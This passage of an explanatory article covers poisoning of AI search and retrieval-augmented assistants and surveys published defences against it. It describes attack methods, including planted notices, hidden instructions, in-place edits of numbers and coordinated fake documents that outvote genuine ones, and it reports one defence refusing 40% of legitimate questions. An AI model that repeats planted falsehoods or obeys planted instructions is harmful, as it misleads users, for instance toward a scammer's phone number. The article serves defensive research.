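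The evidence from forums is weaker. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community for people interested in supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said that companies were using the community to influence AI search engines, in a post quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

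One moderator gave 404 Media an example. A supposedly ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After people replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots to add comments. That is plausible, but it is the moderator's interpretation. Nobody has traced a chatbot's answer back to the post.

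After hearing from moderators about such spam, Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. The agent recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports. The simulation estimates what a campaign could achieve against one research system, but it doesn't measure what the companies on Reddit have achieved.

### Poisoning and ordinary optimisation

Much of this work uses the same techniques as honest marketing. If the bank publishes a page headed "Which number do I call about a lost card?", chatbots will find it more easily. PoisonedRAG also copies the question to get its passages retrieved. The definition of response tampering doesn't clearly separate the two either, since a shop that improves its product page also changes a chatbot's answer.

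The difference between them is deception. The bank's page is true and carries the bank's name. A scammer's Reddit comment giving 555-0199 is false, and a restaurant owner who poses as a satisfied customer misleads readers about who is speaking, even if the food is excellent. A hidden instruction deceives the reader about what the assistant has been asked to do.

The text alone often doesn't show whether someone meant to manipulate an answer. Zhang told 404 Media that a planted restaurant tip is hard to distinguish from a real diner's, and that a moderator can't reasonably ban people from recommending restaurants. Proof of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as account records, leaked plans or the prompt inside a button. These audits and moderators would also miss tampering by a malicious relay, because it leaves no web page behind.

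### What the services changed

Google updated its policy in spring 2026, calling the change a "clarification" and saying that it had long applied its anti-spam rules to AI search, according to *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026). Reddit told 404 Media that it would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. In reply to the Demos findings, OpenAI pointed to teams that disrupt covert influence operations, and a source familiar with Anthropic described similar work there. Google and xAI had not replied when Nilsson-Julien published.

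These are mostly descriptions of existing work, and none comes with a measurement of manipulated answers before and after a change.

A service could also refuse to read certain sites. The Global Disinformation Index proposes a regularly updated list of sites belonging to hostile states. Zhang and colleagues tested a broader block on eight platforms where users post the content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The average number of pages Co-STORM read per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers suspect that the score doesn't capture what first-hand accounts add to a report. The block would not have stopped the BBC journalist's invented claim, which was on his own website.

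## Does checking an answer against its sources reveal tampering?

A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved passages support each claim in the answer. It catches some kinds of tampering but usually misses a planted document, because that document is one of the sources.

Operators mostly install these checks to catch hallucinations, which remain common even when the model is given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise a supplied document. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2%.

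### From an answer to a score

Products differ in the details, but a typical check works like this:

1. Split the answer into claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
2. Pair each claim c with each retrieved passage p.
3. For each pair, estimate e(p, c), the probability that the passage entails the claim. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is.
4. Give each claim the highest probability it got from any passage: s(c) = max e(p, c).
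5. Combine the claims' scores into one score for the answer.
6. Deliver the answer if the score reaches a threshold, and block it otherwise.

A natural-language-inference (NLI) model often does the third step. It reads two texts and divides its probability among three labels. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, lists these as supported, refuted and unverifiable.

Suppose nobody has tampered with the bank's corpus, and the assistant tells a customer: "Call 555-0100 to report a lost card. The line is open day and night. A replacement card is free." According to the fees page, only premium customers get free replacements, so the last claim is wrong for most customers. The table gives invented entailment probabilities for the five retrieved passages.

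| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 (fees) | 4 | 5 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 555-0100 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Open day and night | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Replacement is free | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The mean of the three scores is (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.71. With a threshold of 0.7, the bank delivers the answer. If the check uses the minimum instead, 0.20, the bank blocks it. *Hallucination to Truth* also describes a tool called LEAF, which calculates the share of supported sentences. Here that share is two out of three, or 0.67, so the answer narrowly fails.

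A single false claim lowers the mean score less in a longer answer, so it is easier to miss. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.20, the mean is still 0.875. Using the minimum score instead makes longer answers more likely to be blocked by mistake. If the checker wrongly scores 5% of supported claims below the threshold, and its errors are independent, it will block about 40% of ten-claim answers in which every claim has support. For a phone number, the bank would probably accept more false alarms and use the minimum.

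Splitting the answer into sentences measurably improves the check. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the system they tested, compared it with one of its component models on long news articles and their multi-sentence summaries. The full system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while the component, which read each summary as a whole, caught 21. Of the 15 summaries that only the full system judged correctly, eight depended on reading one sentence at a time.

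### How accurate the checkers are

The oldest of the current approaches uses a general NLI model. A newer one uses a small fact-checking model trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. The best-known of these models is MiniCheck, which matched GPT-4 at fact-checking in 2024. Another approach instructs a language model to compare the claim with the document. In 2026, several companies released decision models, which return a probability instead of text for a question with fixed answers.

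A common test for all of them is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven sets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The score is balanced accuracy. *HalluGuard* (2025), which presents another small checker, gives the formula:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

The first fraction is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and the second is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. One of the eleven sets, RAGTruth, consists of output from RAG systems.

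| Checker | Kind | All eleven sets | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% | 87.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Clef | Decision model | 79.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | General language model | 77.6% | 85.9% |

The first three rows come from Hobbs and Hinson, who took the published scores from the leaderboard in November 2026. The last row comes from *HalluGuard*. The differences between the top scores are too small to matter, since the 95% interval for GauntletScore alone is about two points wide.

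A strong general model seems to do about as well as a specialised one. Hobbs and Hinson found no significant difference, on a sample of 2,992 claims, between their system and its strictest component, a leading general-purpose model, working alone. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), however, added more and more factual errors to answers and checked whether the scores fell. Scores from language-model judges generally reflected the added errors less well than those from a method that split the answer into sentences and checked them with an NLI model. One of those judges had only 4 billion parameters, which may explain part of the disagreement.

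The bank can't tell from balanced accuracy how many alarms would be false. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore accepted 84.9% of 15,102 supported claims and flagged 90.8% of 1,269 unsupported ones. About two thirds of its alarms were therefore false (about 2,280, against 1,150 correct ones). Most claims in ordinary answers are supported, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's checks

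Cloud companies sell groundedness checks as a ready-made service. The AWS documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that gives each answer two scores. The grounding score measures whether the answer agrees with the source and adds nothing to it. The relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question.

In Amazon's example, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but gets a low relevance score. The operator sets a threshold for each score, such as 0.7, and the service blocks any answer that scores below either threshold. In the default version, even a reasonable inference lowers the grounding score. A newer version allows for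 reasoning and conversational phrasing.

The service combines all the sources and evaluates them together. If the bank's context contained three passages with 555-0100 and one with 555-0199, the bank would get a single score that doesn't reveal the disagreement. Amazon's other filters, including its detector for prompt attacks, skip any text that the operator has marked only as a source. They wouldn't examine a planted instruction in a retrieved page unless the operator also marked the page as text to guard.

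Microsoft built its check around a model trained for NLI, which evaluates whether a source document supports a claim, refutes it or does neither, because asking a language model whether an answer was grounded had missed too many unsupported claims. The service can also rewrite unsupported text to fit the source documents, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* points out that this brings the answer closer to the documents but does not guarantee that it is accurate.

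Correcting an answer to match its sources could even complete an attack. Suppose the only passage with a phone number is the planted notice, which gives 555-0199, but the model answers with the correct number, 555-0100, from its training data. The passages don't support 555-0100, so the correction would probably replace it with 555-0199.

### When the planted page is the source

Microsoft describes its check as a comparison with "trusted, user-provided sources". The operator has to make sure the sources are trustworthy, because the checker never tests whether a source is true. *ThinknCheck* (2026) makes this explicit in the prompt it uses to produce training examples for a small checker. The prompt asks whether the document entails the claim, "only using the facts in the document".

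In the bank's case, the assistant repeats 555-0199 from the planted notice. The notice entails the claim, so the claim might score 0.98. The three genuine passages with 555-0100 don't lower this score, because step 4 keeps only the highest score. The answer passes whether the check takes the mean or the minimum.

Answers based on planted facts almost inevitably score as grounded, because the attacker writes the passage to support the false answer. The better the passage supports it, the higher the groundedness score. Fasolino's measure of word overlap similarly counted copied falsehoods as supported.

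But a groundedness check can still catch tampering elsewhere in the pipeline. The result depends on where the false number entered.

| How 555-0199 got into the answer | Do the passages support it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The model hallucinated it | No | Blocked |
| A planted notice states it | Yes | Delivered |
| Somebody altered a genuine passage before the model read it | Yes | Delivered |
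| A poisoned memory contains it, and the check reads only the passages | No | Blocked |
| A relay inserted it before the bank ran the check | No | Blocked |
| A browser plug-in inserted it after the check | No | Delivered |

The bank could also catch the altered passage by having the checker read a fresh copy from the original store. A check run at the model provider, before the answer reaches the relay, would miss the relay's change. So the bank should run the check as late as possible, against the copy of the passages least likely to have been altered.

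The result of the check is harder to predict for planted instructions. An instruction to give customers the number 555-0199 isn't quite a statement that the number is correct, so an NLI model might or might not count it as support. A language-model judge could also follow the instruction, because it reads the same page.

### Entailment as a detector of poisoning

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built an evaluation agent that combines entailment with two other signals and measured how much each contributed. The agent calculates a Trust Index:

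T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F scores how strongly the retrieved documents entail the answer. C measures how well the documents agree with each other. P estimates how likely the documents are to be poisoned, based mainly on suspicious wording, odd formatting and contradictions. The agent flags a case when T is below 0.5.

A high P alone can lower T by at most 0.25, so the agent also multiplies T by a reduction factor when P exceeds 0.70. In an example from Giri and colleagues, T is 0.59 and P is 0.9. The factor is 1 − 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.3 = 0.733, which lowers T to 0.43 and triggers the flag.

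The main test used Llama 3.3 70B and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. It had 85 clean cases and 15 poisoned ones, as calculated from the published rates. The poisoned cases included four kinds of attack.

| Version | Poisoned cases caught (of 15) | Clean cases wrongly flagged (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment alone | 0 | 1 |
| Poison detector alone | 8 | 2 |
| Full Trust Index with the reduction factor | 6 | 0 |

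Entailment alone caught nothing. Adding it and the consistency score to the poison detector removed two false alarms but also lost two correct detections.

The result of zero is evidence that entailment doesn't identify poisoned documents, but it doesn't measure how many false answers would have reached a reader. The researchers counted a case as poisoned if somebody had altered the document behind the question, even if the retriever didn't return that document or the model didn't repeat the falsehood, so some of the 15 answers may have been correct.

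In separate runs for each kind of attack, the full agent caught every added instruction, 53% of added contradictions and 20% of misleading qualifiers. It caught none of the 15 cases in which the script had replaced a name or number in place, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be as high as 20%. Changing 555-0100 to 555-0199 on a genuine help page is this kind of edit. Giri and colleagues conclude that adjusting weights or thresholds would not fix this, and that the agent would need knowledge from outside the retrieved documents.

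Openings such as "Based on the provided context" also lower an answer's entailment score, even when the answer is correct. Qwen 3.5 35B wrote in this hedged style, and the agent wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of the model's 85 clean cases. On a second question set, FEVER, the agent's accuracy was 73%, lower than the 85% it would have reached by never flagging anything.

### A checker with the wrong passage

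In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the false answers fixed and varied the evidence given to the checker, whereas Giri and colleagues varied the poisoning. They built 646 pairs of medical answers, each with a correct answer and a false one that usually differed by a single edit, such as a changed threshold or "without" in place of "with". Checkers had to label each answer as correct or fabricated.

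The researchers tested GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with different kinds of evidence. They report macro F1 scores, which average performance on the two labels. A checker that gives every answer the same label scores 33.3%.

| Evidence supplied to the checker | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| A correct passage | 68% to 91% |
| None | 57% to 60% |
| A wrong passage | Down to about 35% |

So the checker did worse with a wrong passage than with none. Its score fell to about 35%, close to what it would get by calling nearly every answer fabricated. It may have done so because a passage on another subject supports neither the true answer nor the false one.

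A correct passage isn't always enough either. An ordinary NLI model given the correct passage scored only 56.6%. Three annotators with biomedical training scored 53.3% using a retrieved extract, which didn't always contain the detail they needed. Changes to numbers were among the easier edits to catch (76.5%), and a single changed negation was the hardest (58.8%). This is mildly encouraging for checking phone numbers, provided the checker has a genuine passage.

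Kwok and colleagues suggest that a checker should abstain when the passage doesn't resemble the question. In a pool where half the passages were wrong, this rule raised macro F1 from 61.0% to 74.2% on the remaining cases, 99% of which had the right passage. But the wrong passages came from unrelated questions, and their average similarity to the question was 0.03, against 0.37 for the right ones. An attacker deliberately makes a page similar to the question. The bank's planted notice had the highest similarity of all, at 0.86, and would easily pass this test.

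### True evidence for a different question

The passage a checker uses can also be true and on the right subject but answer a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this without publishing anything false. In the paper's opening example, a user asks which film officially won Best Picture. The search agent finds a true page about the film initially announced as the winner and gives that film as its answer.

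The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one into a similar-looking question with a different answer. They then supplemented the agent's search results with documents that truthfully answered the rewritten questions. For the web benchmarks, they simulated this step instead of publishing pages.

Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model from Alibaba, had the largest fall, from 69.3% to 52.0%, and on that benchmark it gave the answer to the neighbouring question 27.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was more resistant, and its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 43.0% to 52.3%. In at least one case, it used the neighbouring answer as a clue.

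Suppose the bank has a separate line for business customers, 555-0142. An outsider gets a true page about that line into the corpus and words it like a general lost-card page. A customer with a personal account asks which number to call, and the assistant replies "Call 555-0142." The passage contains the number, so the grounding score could be high. The reply looks like an answer to the question, so a relevance score might not reveal the error.

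The check therefore also has to compare the passage with the question. One way is to add the question's conditions back to the claim before testing entailment. The claim would become "A personal customer who has lost a card should call 555-0142", which the business page doesn't entail. Zhang and colleagues proposed an explicit test like this but didn't build one. They did tell GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. This cut the share of neighbouring answers from 20.7% to 14.3%, with almost no effect on accuracy when nobody had added documents.

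### Evidence that the checker finds for itself

If the retrieved passages may be poisoned, the checker can ignore them and search for its own evidence, but this works only if the attacker can't tamper with that evidence too.

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked fact-checking systems that retrieve passages and decide whether they support or refute a claim. They planted one to five passages per claim, written to resemble credible reporting, in collections that also held genuine evidence. An attack counted as successful only if it flipped the verdict from supported to refuted or the reverse. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time on average, across 11 models and four sets of claims. Even when genuine passages made up at least half of the evidence, the success rate was 65% to 80%, depending on the type of model.

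A single planted passage among ten had less effect, but it still flipped between 21% and 48% of verdicts when GPT-4o was the fact-checker, depending on the set of claims. Agents that ran repeated searches were also vulnerable, since every search used the same poisoned collection.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, measured how fact-checkers' performance declines as the share of poisoned documents grows. Each fact-checker received three documents about a claim, with zero to three of them poisoned. It then rated the claim on a five-grade scale from "true" to "false" or labelled it "uncertain". The table shows the accuracy of four methods with GPT-5.4 when the attacker had edited key facts in genuine documents.

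| Method | None poisoned | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgment | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Arguments for and against (RAFTS) | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Separate check of each fact (SAFE) | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Several stages of assessment (STEEL) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Accuracy is low even on clean evidence because the label must match exactly, which also exaggerates some of the drops in accuracy. When the researchers gave partial credit for a neighbouring label, RAFTS scored 82.5% on clean evidence and 61.4% with one poisoned document.

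The more elaborate methods gave no general protection. SAFE splits a claim into individual facts, as a groundedness check does, but compares each fact with the same poisoned documents. Editing genuine documents did the most damage of the four attacks in the study. Planted instructions affected the methods very differently. When all three documents contained a planted instruction, the direct judge's accuracy fell to 1.9%, while STEEL's was 42.8%. STEEL did better because its separate stages can identify instruction-like text and keep it from reaching the final decision.

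A careful human fact-checker would also look at where a document came from. Wu and colleagues tested only the text of passages, and acknowledge that real systems also consider the source, publisher and date. Wang and colleagues include these details in their collection, along with links showing when several claims rely on the same source. This information could help a checker recognise copies that it might otherwise count as independent support.

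Separate evidence helps most when different people control it. If the bank's checker searches the public web, a false notice that an attacker published there may reach both the assistant and the checker. If the checker consults a register of official numbers that only the bank's telephone team can edit, the false notice doesn't affect the check. The register doesn't contain 555-0199, so the bank blocks the answer. A formal rule could make the same comparison without a language model.

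Such a register has to cover the question and be up to date. If the bank changes its number and nobody updates the register, the check will block the correct answer. If the register has no entry on the subject, the checker has no relevant evidence, like Kwok and colleagues' checkers when given the wrong passage, and it should abstain. Curated evidence therefore suits short, stable facts such as phone numbers, fees and drug doses. There may be no curated source for a question about yesterday's news.

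### What a citation lets a reader verify

A citation lets the reader repeat part of the check. The reader can open the link and see whether the source exists, whether it supports the answer, and who published it and when.

The first of these already catches many errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. In one American case, eight of nine citations from a law firm's AI tool were fictitious. In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Software can do the first part of that work by confirming that a cited document exists and contains the quoted words.

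A planted document passes these tests because it exists and contains the claim. If the assistant cites the false notice, the customer who opens it will find 555-0199 and may become more confident in the answer. The publisher and date are more useful here, because a customer might notice that the page is on an unfamiliar website or appeared only yesterday. If the attacker placed the notice on the bank's own site, those details would probably look normal too.

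Citations are better at revealing changes made after the answer is generated. Suppose a relay replaces the number in the answer but leaves the link to the genuine help page. A customer who follows the link will see that the number there, 555-0100, is different. But a relay that can change the number can also change the link, and most customers who have just lost a card will probably call the number without opening the link. For them, the number printed on a bank statement is a better check, because the attacker can't edit it.

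## Can genuine documents outvote a planted one?

Genuine documents can outvote a planted one if they form the majority of the retrieved passages that answer the question and the defence relies on agreement between passages. A groundedness check doesn't take the majority into account, because an answer needs only one supporting passage to pass.

### One passage, one vote

The simplest such defence asks the model the same question once per passage, shows it only that passage each time, and counts the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this strategy isolate-then-aggregate and uses it in a defence called RobustRAG. Because the model reads each passage separately, the planted notice can affect only one of the five answers and can't lead the model to dismiss the other passages.

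With the bank's clean corpus, four passages give 555-0100 and the fees passage gives no number, so the vote is four to none. The planted notice adds a vote for 555-0199 and pushes out the lowest-ranked passage, which gave 555-0100. The customer still gets the right number, by three votes to one. A second planted passage would push out another genuine vote and tie the count at two to two.

In general, let L be the right answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer in clean retrieval, and k′ the number of planted passages. Each planted passage can take one vote from the right answer, by displacing a passage that supported it, and give one to a wrong answer. So:

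lead after the attack ≥ L − 2k′

The right answer is safe if its lead in votes, L, is more than twice the number of planted passages, k′. In the bank's case the lead is 4, so the right answer still wins against one planted passage but may only tie against two.

Xiang and colleagues use a slightly sharper condition, because a newly inserted passage can push out only the lowest-ranked ones. They set aside the k′ lowest-ranked clean passages and require a lead of more than k′ among the rest. If the fees passage had ranked last, losing it would have removed no votes, and 555-0100 would have beaten two planted passages three to two. An attacker who can edit existing passages can choose which ones to change, so the factor of two applies again.

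However, the bank never sees the clean vote. Suppose it sees a vote of three to one and assumes that at most one passage is planted. If one of the three is planted, it could have displaced a genuine passage that agreed with the minority, and the clean vote would have been two to two. To be sure of the winner, the bank therefore also needs an observed lead of more than 2k′.

### How RobustRAG combines sentences

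Counting votes is easy for multiple-choice questions, but when answers are written in ordinary text, a program has to recognise "Call 555-0100" and "The lost-card line is 555-0100" as the same answer. RobustRAG has two ways of handling this.

Keyword aggregation has the model answer from each passage, or say that it doesn't know. A program extracts the keywords and counts each one at most once per answer, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating itself. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold:

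μ = min(αn, β)

Here n is the number of answers in which the model didn't abstain, and the operator sets α and β. In the bank's case n is 4. If α is 0.5 and β is 3, the threshold is 2, so 555-0100 is kept with a count of three and 555-0199 is dropped with a count of one. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

Decoding aggregation is meant for longer answers. At each step, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) separately from each passage, and a program adds up the probabilities for each token. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the program uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any passages. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far one planted passage can shift the total.

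With these limits, a program can certify an answer, which means proving that no attacker with k′ passages can make it wrong. For keyword aggregation, the program works out every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive, generates an answer from each set and takes the worst answer. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and could certify 38%, meaning it could prove that an attack on those questions would fail. An undefended system answered 69% correctly, with none certified. The evaluation focused on one planted passage among ten. An attack might also fail on the questions RobustRAG answered correctly but couldn't certify, but there is no proof that it would. The attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran succeeded about 10% of the time, down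 from over 90%.

### Questions that need several passages

Isolating passages causes problems when no single passage contains the whole answer. Suppose one help page says that the premium team handles lost metal cards, and another gives the premium team's number. A customer asks which number to call about a lost metal card. The model can't answer from either page alone, so it abstains both times, leaving no votes to count. RobustRAG can put neighbouring passages into small groups, which helps if both pages land in the same group. But grouping leaves fewer votes, and one planted passage can corrupt its whole group's answer.

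*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss of accuracy while testing a rival defence on three small models. On HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from more than one document, the undefended systems got 71% to 76% right and RobustRAG got 55% to 57%. On Natural Questions, the loss was only 6 to 11 percentage points.

RobustRAG also gave the least protection on HotpotQA. With Mistral-7B, one planted passage among ten produced the attacker's answer on 30% of questions, compared with 3% on MS-MARCO. This is probably because the model abstains on many genuine passages that contain only part of the answer, while the attacker writes the planted passage to answer the question by itself.

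### The largest group that agrees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use separate answers only to choose the passages. The model then reads the chosen passages together.

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone. In the experiments, the program dropped any passage for which the model replied "I don't know".
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other.
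3. The program draws a graph in which each passage is a point, and joins two points if that probability is at least 0.5.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages.
5. The model answers from that set.

In the bank's case, the fees passage drops out at step 1. The planted notice contradicts each of the three genuine passages, which don't contradict one another. The largest set without a contradiction is therefore the three genuine passages, and the model answers 555-0100. This depends on the NLI model treating two different phone numbers as a contradiction, which it might not, since a bank can have more than one number.

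If the NLI model makes no mistakes and fewer than half the passages are planted, the method keeps every genuine passage and discards every planted one. Shen and colleagues also prove that if the model makes some mistakes but at most a fifth of the passages are planted, the chance that the chosen set contains no planted passages approaches 100% as the system retrieves more passages.

That proof requires the NLI model to wrongly label genuine answers as contradicting each other at a rate below 1/(2m), where m is the number of genuine passages. The limit is 6.25% with 8 genuine passages and 0.5% with 100. Retrieving more passages strengthens the guarantee only if the NLI model is accurate enough to meet the stricter limit.

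The table gives results for GPT-4o mini when one of ten passages contained a planted instruction. An AI judge scored the biographies out of 100.

| Method | Natural Questions, no attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked last | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, planted passage ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81 | 10 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61 | 61 |
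| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG's advantage is largest on the biographies, where reducing each answer to keywords loses much of the content. It would still have trouble with the question about the lost metal card, because step 1 discards both pages needed to answer it.

The tie-break could also help an attacker. If two planted notices rank first and second, they form a set as large as that of the two remaining genuine passages that contain a number. The program would choose the planted pair because it ranks higher. Shen and colleagues designed the method for web search, where a high rank is hard to get. The bank's retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question, which an attacker can increase by copying the question into a planted notice.

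### Too alike or too different

TrustRAG (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a defence that treats close similarity between documents as a warning sign, on the reasoning that texts generated to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other. *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that TrustRAG groups documents by their embeddings, filters out suspiciously tight clusters, and then resolves conflicts among the remaining documents.

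This works against an attacker who plants five versions of a passage, but a single planted notice has no copies to resemble. In tests by Si and colleagues with a Mistral model, attacks on TrustRAG succeeded on 0% to 3.6% of questions at the highest level of poisoning, but on 11.8% to 14.5% at the lowest. The bank's genuine pages might also look suspicious if they all repeat one standard sentence about lost cards.

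Si and colleagues propose SeCon-RAG, a defence that tries to avoid discarding good documents. Its first stage removes a document only if two tests flag it. One test looks for tight clusters. In the other, a language model extracts the people and things a document mentions, its purpose and the relations it describes, then compares these with those of ten documents that a person has verified. In the second stage, the model checks whether each retrieved document fits the question, the other documents and its own knowledge, and answers using only the documents that pass this check.

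At the lowest level of poisoning, attacks succeeded on 4.5% to 10.2% of questions, somewhat less often than against TrustRAG. The second stage seems to stop more attacks than the first. On HotpotQA at the highest level of poisoning, removing the second stage raised the attack success rate from 8% to 56%, while removing the first raised it to 25%. But part of the second stage relies on information from the model's training, which may not include the bank's number. The first stage also depends on ten verified documents being a fair sample of genuine ones.

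RAGSentinel makes the opposite assumption to TrustRAG and removes passages that differ too much from the others. It runs the question through a separate encoder, then runs it again with each passage added, and records how the encoder's internal state changes:

δᵢ = h(question, passage i) − h(question)

After limiting unusually large changes, RAGSentinel subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the results. A few extreme values move this point much less than they can move an average. RAGSentinel keeps the passages closest to this point and to their nearest neighbours, up to half of those retrieved.

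Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every planted passage if fewer than half of the passages are planted, the genuine ones lie close together, and each planted one lies far enough from all the genuine ones. With Mistral-7B and one planted passage among ten, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 34% to 60% of questions without a defence, 14% to 18% with TrustRAG, and 4% to 9% with RAGSentinel. Once four or more passages were planted, the system with RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

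RAGSentinel can also reduce accuracy considerably when nobody is attacking. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on clean passages fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO, probably because RAGSentinel discards about half the passages even when all are genuine. Attackers who knew the method did only slightly better, reaching 11% on HotpotQA, but the test didn't let them query the encoder. The default encoder is free to download, so a real attacker could guess which one the bank uses and practise against it.

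### A writer that never reads the documents

A model can detect that passages conflict and still repeat the planted one. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information. The attack still succeeded on 24% of questions, compared with 34% without the instruction.

Their defence therefore keeps the retrieved text away from the component that writes the answer. An extractor turns the documents into short claims in a fixed format, such as "lost-card line; number; 555-0100", each labelled with its source. An auditor compares the claims without access to the documents. A gate checks whether the approved claims are enough to answer the question, and a writer then composes the answer from those claims alone.

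The auditor gives each claim c a risk score:

R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

S is the share of other documents' claims on the same subject that agree with c. I measures how much the answer would change without c. The auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65. In the bank's case, no other document agrees with 555-0199, so S is 0. If I is 0.9, R is also 0.9 and the auditor rejects the claim. For each claim of 555-0100, two of the other three claims agree, so S is 2/3. Removing one of three matching claims would barely change the answer, so I is low. If I is 0.1, R is about 0.03.

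A true claim found in only one document can get the same high score as a planted one. The gate's written instructions also treat evidence from a single document as insufficient. Yu and colleagues relaxed this rule for the reported tests, applying it only when the extractor had little confidence in the claim. With an earlier, stricter gate that required more than two supporting documents, the system answered only 32% of clean questions on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Relaxing the gate raised that to 58%.

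Across five sets of questions, the attack succeeded on 2.1% of questions with Cordon-MAS, 14.3% with RobustRAG, 26.0% with TrustRAG and 27.5% with no defence. The 2.1% is uncertain because each set had only 50 questions or slightly fewer, and a second sample from SciFact gave a success rate of 26.5%, compared with 2.0% in the first.

Cordon-MAS also refused to answer 40% of clean questions. It answered about 49% of all clean questions correctly. The undefended system answered every one, getting about 53% right and the other 47% wrong. Refusal may suit a medical service better than a bank's help desk, where the customer still needs a phone number to call.

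The separation should work better against planted instructions than against planted facts. An instruction to give customers the number 555-0199 isn't a factual claim, so the extractor should leave it out, although it still reads the instruction and could be misled by it. A false phone number stated as fact fits the claim format, so the extractor would probably include it.

### When the majority is wrong

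All of these defences compare passages with one another. Apart from TrustRAG's search for tight clusters, they largely depend on genuine passages outnumbering planted ones. Agreement is good evidence only if the passages are independent, meaning each author had their own way of knowing the answer.

An attacker with many accounts or websites can make a planted claim look widely supported. When Yu and colleagues planted several documents that supported each other, 70.3% of these attacks got past the auditor and 63.3% got through the whole pipeline. In the bank's case, two planted passages force a tie and three win the vote. The thousands of fake websites attributed to the Social Design Agency would supply far more than three.

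Copying can give one source several votes even when nobody intends to rig the count. Suppose the bank's four help pages all take the lost-card number from one template. Somebody who tampers with the template changes all four votes, as does an employee who mistypes the number there. A program could count copied pages as one, but it would have to recognise the copies. It could miss copies that have been paraphrased, and it might mistake independently checked pages for copies because two authors wrote nearly the same sentence about a phone number.

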